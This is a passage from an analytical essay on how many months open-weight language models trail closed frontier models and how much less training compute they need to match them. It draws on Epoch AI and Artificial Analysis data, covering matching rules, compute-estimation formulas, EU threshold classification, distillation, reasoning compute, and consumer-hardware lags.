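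There are two good ways to avoid this problem. One is to count each unmatched level as a wait of at least its length so far, as medical researchers do with patients still alive at the end of a study. In Epoch's table, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro would count as a wait of at least 6.3 months as of May 28, 2026. The other is to date each gap to the open-weight release that closed it, as the 17-benchmark analysis does, so that recent and older gaps are comparable.

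Dating gaps this way can still give numbers that look wrong for an individual model. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, the analysts replied that the model itself was less far behind, but had closed a gap that had been open for ten months. The same thing happens with K2.6 on the ECI, where it raised the open-weight best from K2.5's 148.22 to 151.60. Within that range, open-weight developers had waited 8.4 months to match scores up to GPT-5's, 6.4 months for the next small part and 5.0 months for the rest. Weighted by points, the average wait is 6.9 months, compared with a look-back lag of 5.0.

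Even that average depends on the list of models. GLM-5.1, which Zhipu AI released thirteen days before K2.6, scores 149.94, but Epoch's table leaves blank whether it has open weights. If it does, K2.6 closed the gap only at levels above that score, and the average wait falls to 5.3 months.

Any measure that uses first crossings also has a selection problem, which the analysts call a winner's curse. Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to cross a threshold is likely to be one that had good luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed group more chances at a lucky early crossing and lengthens the measured lag.

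### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the open-weight lag. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the 2024 report compared models on individual benchmarks and found lags of roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. TIME's coverage gave an overall lag of about one year. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the fourfold spread between tasks shows that any single average can be misleading.

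In October 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI instead and reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each ECI level, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, then averaged over the levels. It counted statistical ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2 was treated as matching GPT-4 after about fourteen months, although it scored one point less.

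The gap averaged 3.5 months, even though one level took fourteen months to match, because other levels took far less time. In mid-2024 the gap sometimes closed completely. Epoch rated Llama 3.1-405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The October average was probably too low, because it covered only levels that both groups had reached. The best open-weight model scored at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, while GPT-5 scored 150. The average therefore left out the range of about ten points that only closed models had reached, except where scores were statistically tied.

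But Epoch also warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because several newer open-weight models had too few benchmark results for an ECI score. The later table partly supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of those models, scored slightly below R1, but a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored more than three points above R1.

The third estimate puts the average lag from January 1 to May 28, 2026, at four months. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day was the time since that date.

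The researchers used bootstrap samples to define "significantly better". They drew many random samples of the benchmark scores, each the same size as the full set and with repeats allowed, and refitted the ECI to each one. They compared the two models within each sample so that anything that raised or lowered both scores together would cancel out. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

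That rule is lenient, because an open-weight model could score lower in 94 out of 100 samples and still count as a match. Noisier data also produce more ties and therefore a shorter lag. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. I would treat six months as the better answer for most readers, who want to know when an open-weight model actually reached the closed model's level.

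Epoch describes the four-month lag as slightly larger than October's three, but the two methods differ too much for the comparison to be very informative. For DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, the October method measured from GPT-4's release and got fourteen months. The 2026 method would measure from the last day GPT-4 still led, February 14, 2024 in the newer table, and get less than three months. But the 2026 method also includes the days after an open-weight release, which raises its estimate because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. In any case, four months is well inside October's confidence interval.

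### The gap in points

Epoch also measured the gap in ECI points. From January to May 2026, the best closed model was on average 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This number doesn't depend on how ties are handled, so it offers a check on the lag in months.

GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026, with an ECI of 158.22. That is 8.2 points above GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier, so the frontier moved by about one point a month. At that speed, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about eight months, with a confidence interval of seven to eleven months. The eight-month lag is twice Epoch's headline lag and longer than the six-month lag under the strict rule.

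The frontier's speed depends somewhat on the endpoints. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the table, the frontier rose 5.9 points in 5.1 months, or 1.15 points a month. At that rate, the 8-point gap is about seven months. The strict rule probably gives a lower figure because it also credits open-weight models with advances they have only partly matched, as in the K2.6 example. Six to eight months seems a fairer summary of early 2026 than four.

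The 8 points are not comparable with the 7 points that Epoch found in October 2025 (90% interval 0 to 14), because Epoch has since refitted the index with more data, which changed what a point means in the part of the scale around o3 and GPT-5. In the October table, those two models were as much as 5.9 points apart, and in the newer one they are 2.7 apart.

### Trackers that use Artificial Analysis scores

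*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) also applies the look-back formula, using scores from version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for every model, including old ones. As of June 17, 2026, 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracked had scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. The latest was GLM-5.2, which trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026.

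Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, published the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on December 3, 2026. He used a different Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

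The 93-day lag is measured up to December 3. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days, and it would have been 52 if Moonshot's paid service had counted as the release. The release-day figure shows how fast Moonshot caught up, while the December 3 figure compares what people could download that day with what they could rent. Ergo's figures, 175 and 177 days, are almost the same because it had been out for only two days.

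Changing the scale can matter more than any of these choices. The table below compares the two trackers' results with those from applying the same look-back formula to the ECI. All figures are in months at release.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Artificial Analysis scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 1.1 | 2.3 (Progress Index) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.4 | 9.8 (Intelligence Index 4.1) |
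| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1.1 | 4.3 (Progress Index) |

For all three models, the Artificial Analysis scores give the longer lag. In April 2026 the ECI gave the longer lag instead. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on the ECI, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released four days later, was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index. The scales disagree partly because a small difference in score can substantially change the date from which the lag is measured. Kimi K2.5, for example, scores 148.22 on the ECI, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro, so its lag is measured from GPT-5 and comes to 5.7 months. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, its lag would be measured from o3-pro and come to 7.6 months.

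The Intelligence Index is especially unreliable for old models. Version 4.1 uses tests that are hard for 2026 models, and models from 2023 score so low on them that their order is mostly noise. One small model, Solar Mini, had to be removed from the tracker by hand because the index placed it above stronger open-weight models of its time. I don't put much trust in the tracker's lags for the earliest models.

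The scales also show different trends. On the Intelligence Index, the lag fell from nearly 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown to roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and longer on private ones. The ECI better fits this pattern of growth since R1, with lags of 1.1 months for R1 and 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6. Raschka's release-day lags show no clear trend, with 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

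A model's standing can also differ between two indexes from the same company. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. On that index, the gap would be timed from Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1.

Someone with a specific use for a model may do better to test the models on that use. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for people who run the CMS experiment, a particle detector at CERN. The best setup with an open-weight Qwen model matched GPT-5.3, which had come out about four months before the study, but was behind GPT-5.5. Four months is close to the general estimates, although results from one task and one family of open-weight models aren't enough to confirm them.

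### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All these lags start when a closed model becomes available, or at least when someone outside the company can test it. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a closed developer holds a model back for *h*<sub>closed</sub> months after training and an open-weight developer holds its own back for *h*<sub>open</sub> months, then

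lag between the ends of training = measured lag + *h*<sub>closed</sub> − *h*<sub>open</sub>

OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Counting from then, Llama 3.1-405B took about 23 months to pass GPT-4, instead of the sixteen months counted from GPT-4's release. If Meta delayed releasing Llama after training it, that delay should be subtracted from the 23 months.

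If the delays stay the same from year to year, they shift every lag by the same amount and do not affect the trend. But changes in the delays can distort it. For example, if closed developers start testing their models for longer before release, the measured lag shrinks even though open-weight developers have not become faster.

Withholding models altogether distorts the gap in points immediately but the look-back lag only later. Suppose closed developers gain one point a month, open-weight developers are always five months behind, and the closed developers then stop releasing models but keep improving them internally. The gap in points starts to shrink at once because the best public closed score stops rising. The look-back lag stays at five months, since each new open-weight model still matches a closed model from five months before. After five months, the open-weight models pass the last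 public closed model and the measured lag disappears, even though the real lag is still five months.

Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so its estimate may understate the true gap. This makes no difference to a company choosing among the models it can use today. But the published lags probably understate how long a government has between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its free availability, and only the closed developers could say by how much.

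## Estimating how much less compute the matching model used

Measuring a lag requires only scores and release dates, but estimating a compute ratio also requires each model's training compute. Most closed models released since 2025 have no reliable estimate of it. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, seventeen models set a new high on the ECI between March 2023 and April 2026, counting only the best when several came out on the same day. Epoch gives training compute for three of them: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It has no figure for any of the seven that came after GPT-5.

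As a result, we often know the lag but not the compute ratio. For example, open-weight developers took 9.4 months to pass o3, but without a figure from OpenAI for o3's training compute, nobody can say how much less they used. Some leading open-weight models also lack a compute estimate, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but estimating its training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which has to come from the developer.

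### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes both a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives an estimate of training compute. The formula approximates the sum of the operations in every layer of the model. For the original Transformer, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page calculates the full sum as 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 1.4 times as much. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters, which only store a list of numbers for each word fragment and so take almost no arithmetic to use. Such parameters are usually a small share of the total in today's large models, so the formula is more accurate for them.

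If the number of tokens is missing, the next best evidence is the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumes that the model used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and that utilization was 30%. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10²². Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because that doesn't require guessing the utilization.

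Sometimes only the cost of a training run is known. Dividing it by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Suppose a run cost $100 million, the amount reported for GPT-4, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. If a chip cost $2 an hour and utilization was 30%, the run took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a chip cost $1 an hour and utilization was 50%, it took 5.4 × 10²⁵. Ordinary uncertainty about rental price and utilization can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than three, and a reported cost may also include salaries or earlier experiments.

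When very little public information is available about a model, Epoch sometimes infers its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. These estimates are useless for a compute ratio because they assume that models with the same scores took about the same compute. A matched pair would therefore have a ratio near 1, however much less compute the follower actually used. Epoch warns against using the estimates to study how scores relate to compute, and its database has a field showing which method produced each estimate. The table of ECI scores omits that field, so anyone who takes compute figures from the table should look up the method separately. This check matters most for leading models from 2024, because Epoch used the benchmark method on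 that group.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch gives each model a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval around the estimate. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 in either direction. "Likely" means a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means a factor of about 31.

A missing detail can lower an estimate's confidence label. MedBERT's developers reported that training the medical language model took a week on one V100, but they did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units. Those details could change the estimate fourfold, so Epoch considers "Likely" the right label. GPT-4's estimate depends on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. The *Estimation* page uses it as an example of "Speculative", but the 2026 table labels it "Likely".

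Epoch's confidence label covers parameters, dataset size and training compute, and reflects the least certain value that Epoch has filled in. Kimi K2.6 is therefore labelled "Confident" even though its training compute is blank.

A ratio contains the errors of both estimates. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they combine like the sides of a right triangle. With *a* and *b* as the two errors in powers of ten (0.5 for Confident, 1 for Likely, 1.5 for Speculative),

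error of the ratio = √(*a*² + *b*²)

For a "Likely" and a "Confident" model, this is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 powers of ten, or a factor of 13.

| Labels of the two models | 90% error factor of the ratio |
|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | 5 |
| Confident and Likely | 13 |
| Likely and Likely | 26 |
| Confident and Speculative | 38 |
| Likely and Speculative | 64 |

These factors probably overstate the uncertainty in many cases. A compute estimate can be more reliable than its label suggests if the uncertainty is mainly in the parameter count or dataset size. Errors shared by both models, such as the same wrong guess about utilization, cancel out in the ratio. Still, a ratio of 6 or 8 between a closed model and an open-weight one strongly suggests that the matching model used less compute, though how much less remains quite uncertain.

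### Matched pairs

The pairs below all come from Epoch's 2026 table. A compute ratio below 1 means that the later model took more training compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Lag (months) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 125.96, 125.71 | 2.1 × 10²⁵, 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Likely, Confident | 14.8 | 7.0 |
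| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 125.96, 129.05 | 2.1 × 10²⁵, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Likely, Confident | 16.3 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 125.96, 129.40 | 2.1 × 10²⁵, 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely, Confident | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 125.96, 133.13 | 2.1 × 10²⁵, 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Likely, Confident | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.03, 142.19 | 3.3 × 10²⁵, 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Likely, Confident | 3.1 | 8.3 |
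| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 147.43, 148.22 | 5.0 × 10²⁶, 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Speculative, Likely | 6.6 | 86 |

Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model to score above GPT-4, used no less training compute than GPT-4 did. Qwen2-72B, released a month earlier, used 7.0 times less compute than GPT-4 and scored a quarter of an ECI point below it, which is a statistical tie. If a tie counts as a match, Qwen2-72B was the first to match GPT-4 with less compute. If only a higher score counts, the first model known to do so was Qwen2.5-72B, released two months after Llama 3.1-405B. That moves the date of the first match by more than three months and lowers the compute ratio to 2.7.

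DeepSeek-V3 is a poor match for GPT-4 because it scored seven points higher. Its developer could presumably have reached GPT-4's level earlier or with less compute. Ho and colleagues' measurements of how capability grew with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models allow a rough correction. The slopes averaged about nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, seven points are worth about 6.4 times the compute, which would raise the ratio from 6.4 to about 41. The individual generations' slopes give ratios from about 30 to 85. These figures are imprecise, and DeepSeek's models may not scale like Meta's, but the correction is too large to ignore. Phi-4 provides some support for it, having beaten GPT-4 by five points in the same month as DeepSeek-V3 with a ratio of about 23.

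The error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute matters just as much. With an error factor of 13, the uncorrected ratio of 6.4 has a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 84. On the same assumptions, there is nearly a 90% chance that DeepSeek-V3 used less compute than GPT-4.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are almost exactly equal on the ECI, so their pair needs no correction for overshoot. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a frontier model when it came out, because OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, had scored 142.83. The lag is 5.3 months when measured from o1's release and 3.1 months when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Epoch has no compute figure for o1, so the compute ratio between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is unknown. Choosing a pair because both models have compute estimates can therefore give the wrong starting date.

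Grok 4 has the same problem, since o3-pro had scored higher a month before. Its ratio of 86 is also misleading because GPT-5 came out 29 days after Grok 4, scored higher, and took about an eighth of the compute by Epoch's estimate. Probably xAI, Grok 4's developer, used much more compute than that level of capability required, or one of the two speculative estimates is badly off, or both, since the field is unlikely to have become eight times more efficient in a month. Measured against GPT-5, Kimi K2.5's ratio is 11, though K2.5 scored almost two points lower. The 90% interval for the ratio of 86 runs from about 1.4 to 5,500.

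### Which models fall below the EU's line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By Epoch's central estimates, every closed model in the table of pairs is above that threshold, as is Llama 3.1-405B. The two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 are below it.

Being below the line is a poor indicator of how capable a model is. The first Mistral Large, a closed model from February 2024, took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 121. Kimi K2.5 scores 27 points higher with about half the compute.

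DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to classify. Epoch's estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 3% below the line, but Epoch labels it "Likely", so the true value could be several times higher or lower. The chance that it is above the line is close to even. To settle the question, a regulator would need figures from DeepSeek and would have to decide what to count. The Act counts cumulative compute, and its recitals mention fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the main training run. At Epoch's estimate, a few percent of extra compute from either would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the line.

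Many models may still exceed a training compute threshold even as others match their capabilities with less compute and fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates the growth in large training runs and predicts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Later training, experiments and synthetic data

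Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, for example with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns high scores on tasks the model attempts. The parameters-and-tokens formula usually covers only pretraining. Epoch includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

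Including later training in the total makes little difference when that training is small. Epoch's figure for the original DeepSeek-R1 is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 6% more than for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. But later training can be much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, which continued K2's training, brought the total to 5.8 × 10²⁴. Counting only the compute Moonshot added for K2.5 would raise the ratio of Grok 4's compute to K2.5's from 86 to almost 180.

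Closed developers have also shifted toward training after pretraining. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 by concentrating on this later training of a smaller model. As this stage grows, estimates based on pretraining alone will miss more of the total compute. The ratio between two models stays the same if the estimates omit the same percentage of each model's compute. Otherwise, the direction of the error depends on which model had the larger share of later training.

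Failed runs and small experiments are also missing from the count, and the two developers may differ more here. A leader has to find out what works, while a follower can often read about it. If *e*<sub>leader</sub> and *e*<sub>follower</sub> are the FLOP spent on experiments for every FLOP in the final run, then

full ratio = measured ratio × (1 + *e*<sub>leader</sub>) / (1 + *e*<sub>follower</sub>)

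Suppose the leader used four times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, and the follower used equal amounts on each. A measured ratio of 6.4 would then become 6.4 × 5/2 = 16. Developers rarely publish these amounts, so the correction is hard to make. It is also unnecessary when estimating how much hardware it takes to repeat a known recipe, since only the final run matters. An estimate of how much compute it takes to become a competitive developer should include the experiments.

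Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, also takes compute to produce, and this compute is easier to estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the model's active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, about 7% of the compute used to train Qwen2-72B. If the developer kept only one token in ten, producing a trillion usable tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds of Qwen2-72B's training compute. The compute needed for synthetic data therefore depends heavily on how much of it the developer throws away, and developers rarely disclose that number either.

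### Whether to count distilled models

When a model is distilled from a teacher, its training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so counting the teacher doubles the distilled model's total from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ignoring the small amount of compute used in the further training.

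Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main analysis of algorithmic progress. They want to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and a teacher or a large amount of synthetic data can raise capability with compute from outside that run. Developers who train a small student mostly reuse an earlier, compute-intensive run, but the result might make it seem that they have learned to train far more efficiently. A developer without access to a teacher could not get the same result with as little compute.

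The argument for keeping distilled models is that most later developers will have access to a teacher. By the time a follower tries to match a frontier model, that model is usually available through a paid service, and open-weight models of nearly the same strength may be free to download. The follower doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training run. Adding the whole run to every student's compute also counts it many times over. DeepSeek used R1 to train at least three students and also offered R1 itself as a product.

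Leaving out distilled models is also difficult in practice. Developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs, so the list would exclude only models whose developers admitted to distillation. Even for Meta's well-documented Llama 3.1, Ho and colleagues could say only that the smaller versions were not distilled "to our knowledge".

Keeping distilled models seems the better default for measuring a catch-up lag, because the usual question is how soon others can match an existing capability and how much of their own compute they need. But the result then depends on access to teacher models. If closed developers found a way to stop others from training on their models' outputs, and no open-weight model was good enough to use instead, the compute needed to catch up could rise again. A published ratio should therefore name the teacher where one is known and give the teacher's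 training compute separately. Adding it to the follower's compute would hide how much new compute the follower needed.

### Compute used to answer questions

A model can also score higher by using more compute to answer each question, which the training total doesn't include. If the follower reasons at length and the frontier model doesn't, the follower will seem to have needed less training compute than it would have if both had used the same amount of compute per question.

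Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. This gain includes the effects of both reinforcement learning and longer answers. Reasoning helps a lot in these subjects, so the factor is probably smaller on a broad index.

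GPT-4.5 and the original DeepSeek-R1 show how reasoning can distort a comparison. R1 came out five weeks before GPT-4.5 and scored two points higher on the ECI with 109 times less training compute, but only R1 was a reasoning model. Dividing by ten for the effect of reasoning would leave a ratio of about 11, much closer to those of the more evenly matched pairs.

A model's settings can also affect the estimate. In October 2025, Epoch AI published separate ECI scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different limits on how much it could reason, although its training compute was the same for each score.

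| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit | ECI (October 2025 version) |
|---|---|
| None | 136.16 |
| 16,000 tokens | 138.21 |
| 32,000 tokens | 139.00 |
| 64,000 tokens | 139.14 |

Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same score as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which came out four weeks later. The first DeepSeek model to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the 64,000-token limit is the May 2025 version of R1, released three months after Claude. This change in setting more than triples the lag but only lowers the compute ratio from 9.7 to 8.3. The 2026 table combines the settings, so it can't be used for this check.

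How much the extra compute for reasoning matters depends on how often people use the model. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 2 × 22 billion × 10,000 = 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 11 billion such answers. A small group that needs a few thousand answers would use a trivial amount of compute compared with training. A company with many millions of daily users could use more compute on answers within months than it used on training.

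Developers also make the opposite trade, training a small model on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws recommend, which are a standard guide to getting the most from a training budget. A developer who cared only about training compute could probably have reached the same scores with less of it, so the measured ratio may be too low for these models.

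The best comparison tests models with similar limits on reasoning and reports the average number of tokens per answer alongside the training compute. If only each model's best score is available, a match between a reasoning model and an older model without reasoning shows that the capability now takes less training compute, but not that it takes less compute to use.

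## Timing the gap for small models

A model that runs on a home computer has to be small as well as open-weight, so its lag can't be shorter than the lag for open-weight models overall, if both are measured on the same scale with the same matching rule. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025). It compares the frontier with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, and finds average lags of about 6 to 12 months.

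### What fits on one card

The limit is the card's memory, which has to hold the model's parameters, a cache for the text the model is working on, and some overhead:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

Epoch assumes that users compress a model's parameters to about 4 bits each, which in practice takes 0.54 bytes per parameter. It allows 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB, which leaves room for about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for about 40 billion. The study's cut-offs are 28 billion parameters for the first card and 40 billion for the second, so part of the progress it measures comes from the newer card's larger memory.

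The cut-offs are generous for models that reason at length. Epoch notes that some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would enlarge the cache to about 15 GiB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for several of the study's 32-billion-parameter models, although there are ways to shrink the cache.

### Lags on four scales

Epoch fitted a straight line to the best scores over time for each group of models and averaged the distance between the two lines.

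| Scale | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning, a harder MMLU | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 |

The first three lags agree partly because the Intelligence Index includes the other two benchmarks. Individual models show similar lags. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, came within two points of o1 on all three scales, 7.3 months after the December 2024 date that Epoch gives for o1.

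The LM Arena lag is longer, but it was shrinking. It took 12.4 months for a small model to match the rating of GPT-4's June 2023 version, 16 months for the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, 10 months for GPT-4o, and 9.2 months for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models gained 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80. At those rates the lag would shrink by almost seven months every year and soon reach zero, so the difference in rates can't last. The average lag over the whole period is a poor guide to the lag at its start or end.

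Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Compression could also lengthen it, because public leaderboards mostly test models at higher precision than 4 bits, and the compressed version that fits on the card may do slightly worse. But users who accept slower answers can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, which Epoch thinks would shorten the lag modestly.

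Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the policy conclusion that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study measured average lags on four general scales, and one of those lags was longer than a year. A specific dangerous capability could take more or less time than the average to reach small models.

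### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models, which runs through October 2026, includes no update to the consumer-hardware study. Epoch's May 2026 table of ECI scores allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 25, 2026, has an ECI of 144.88 and 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3, from April 16, 2025, scored higher, so the lag is at least 10.3 months.

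The estimate rests on one model, whose score has a wide error range of 141.0 to 151.4. If we hold the other models' scores fixed, the low end gives a lag of about 14 months and the high end about 3 months. Epoch AI scored the version that Alibaba hosts, and its table has no entry for whether the weights are open. The estimate applies to home users only if a downloadable version is equally good.

There is even less evidence for phones. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o after 23 months with 450 times fewer parameters. The comparison uses HumanEval, an old test of short programs on which GPT-4o already scored about 90%, so the 23 months are best read as a minimum for phones. The factor of 450 is also doubtful, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count.

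### Why a small model can take so much training

None of these lags tells us how much training compute the small model saved. Meta's Llama 2-70B and Google's Gemma 2 9B show how misleading a parameter count can be. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B* page gives that model, from July 2023, an ECI of 106. Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 9B* page gives the Google model, released eleven months later, an ECI of 113. (Gemma scored 119.4 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, before Epoch AI changed the index's method in November 2026.)

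Gemma has about an eighth of Llama's parameters, but training it took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.1 × 10²³ for Llama. The saving in compute is 47%, less than half. The reason is easier to see if we write the usual formula with *N* for parameters and *r* for training tokens per parameter. The number of tokens is then *r* × *N*, and

training compute ≈ 6 × *r* × *N*²

If *r* had stayed the same, a model 7.8 times smaller would have taken about 60 times less compute. But Llama 2-70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, and Gemma's training compute implies about 8 trillion tokens, or 885 per parameter. Using 31 times as many tokens per parameter reduces the compute saving from about 60-fold to just under 2-fold.

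Gemma scores seven points higher than Llama 2-70B, so the two aren't an exact match. On the older ECI scale, Meta's models gained roughly nine points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model that only equalled Llama 2-70B might have needed about an eleventh of Llama's compute, and it could also have been smaller than Gemma. However, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists Gemma as distilled from Gemma 2 27B, which took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Including the teacher's training compute brings Gemma's total to about three times Llama's.

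Gemma's long training fits a trend among open-weight models, whose training data per parameter grew 3.1-fold a year to about 20 times the Chinchilla optimum. That optimum comes from a DeepMind study that trained more than 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. The study found that parameters and training data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so open-weight models reached about 400 tokens per parameter.

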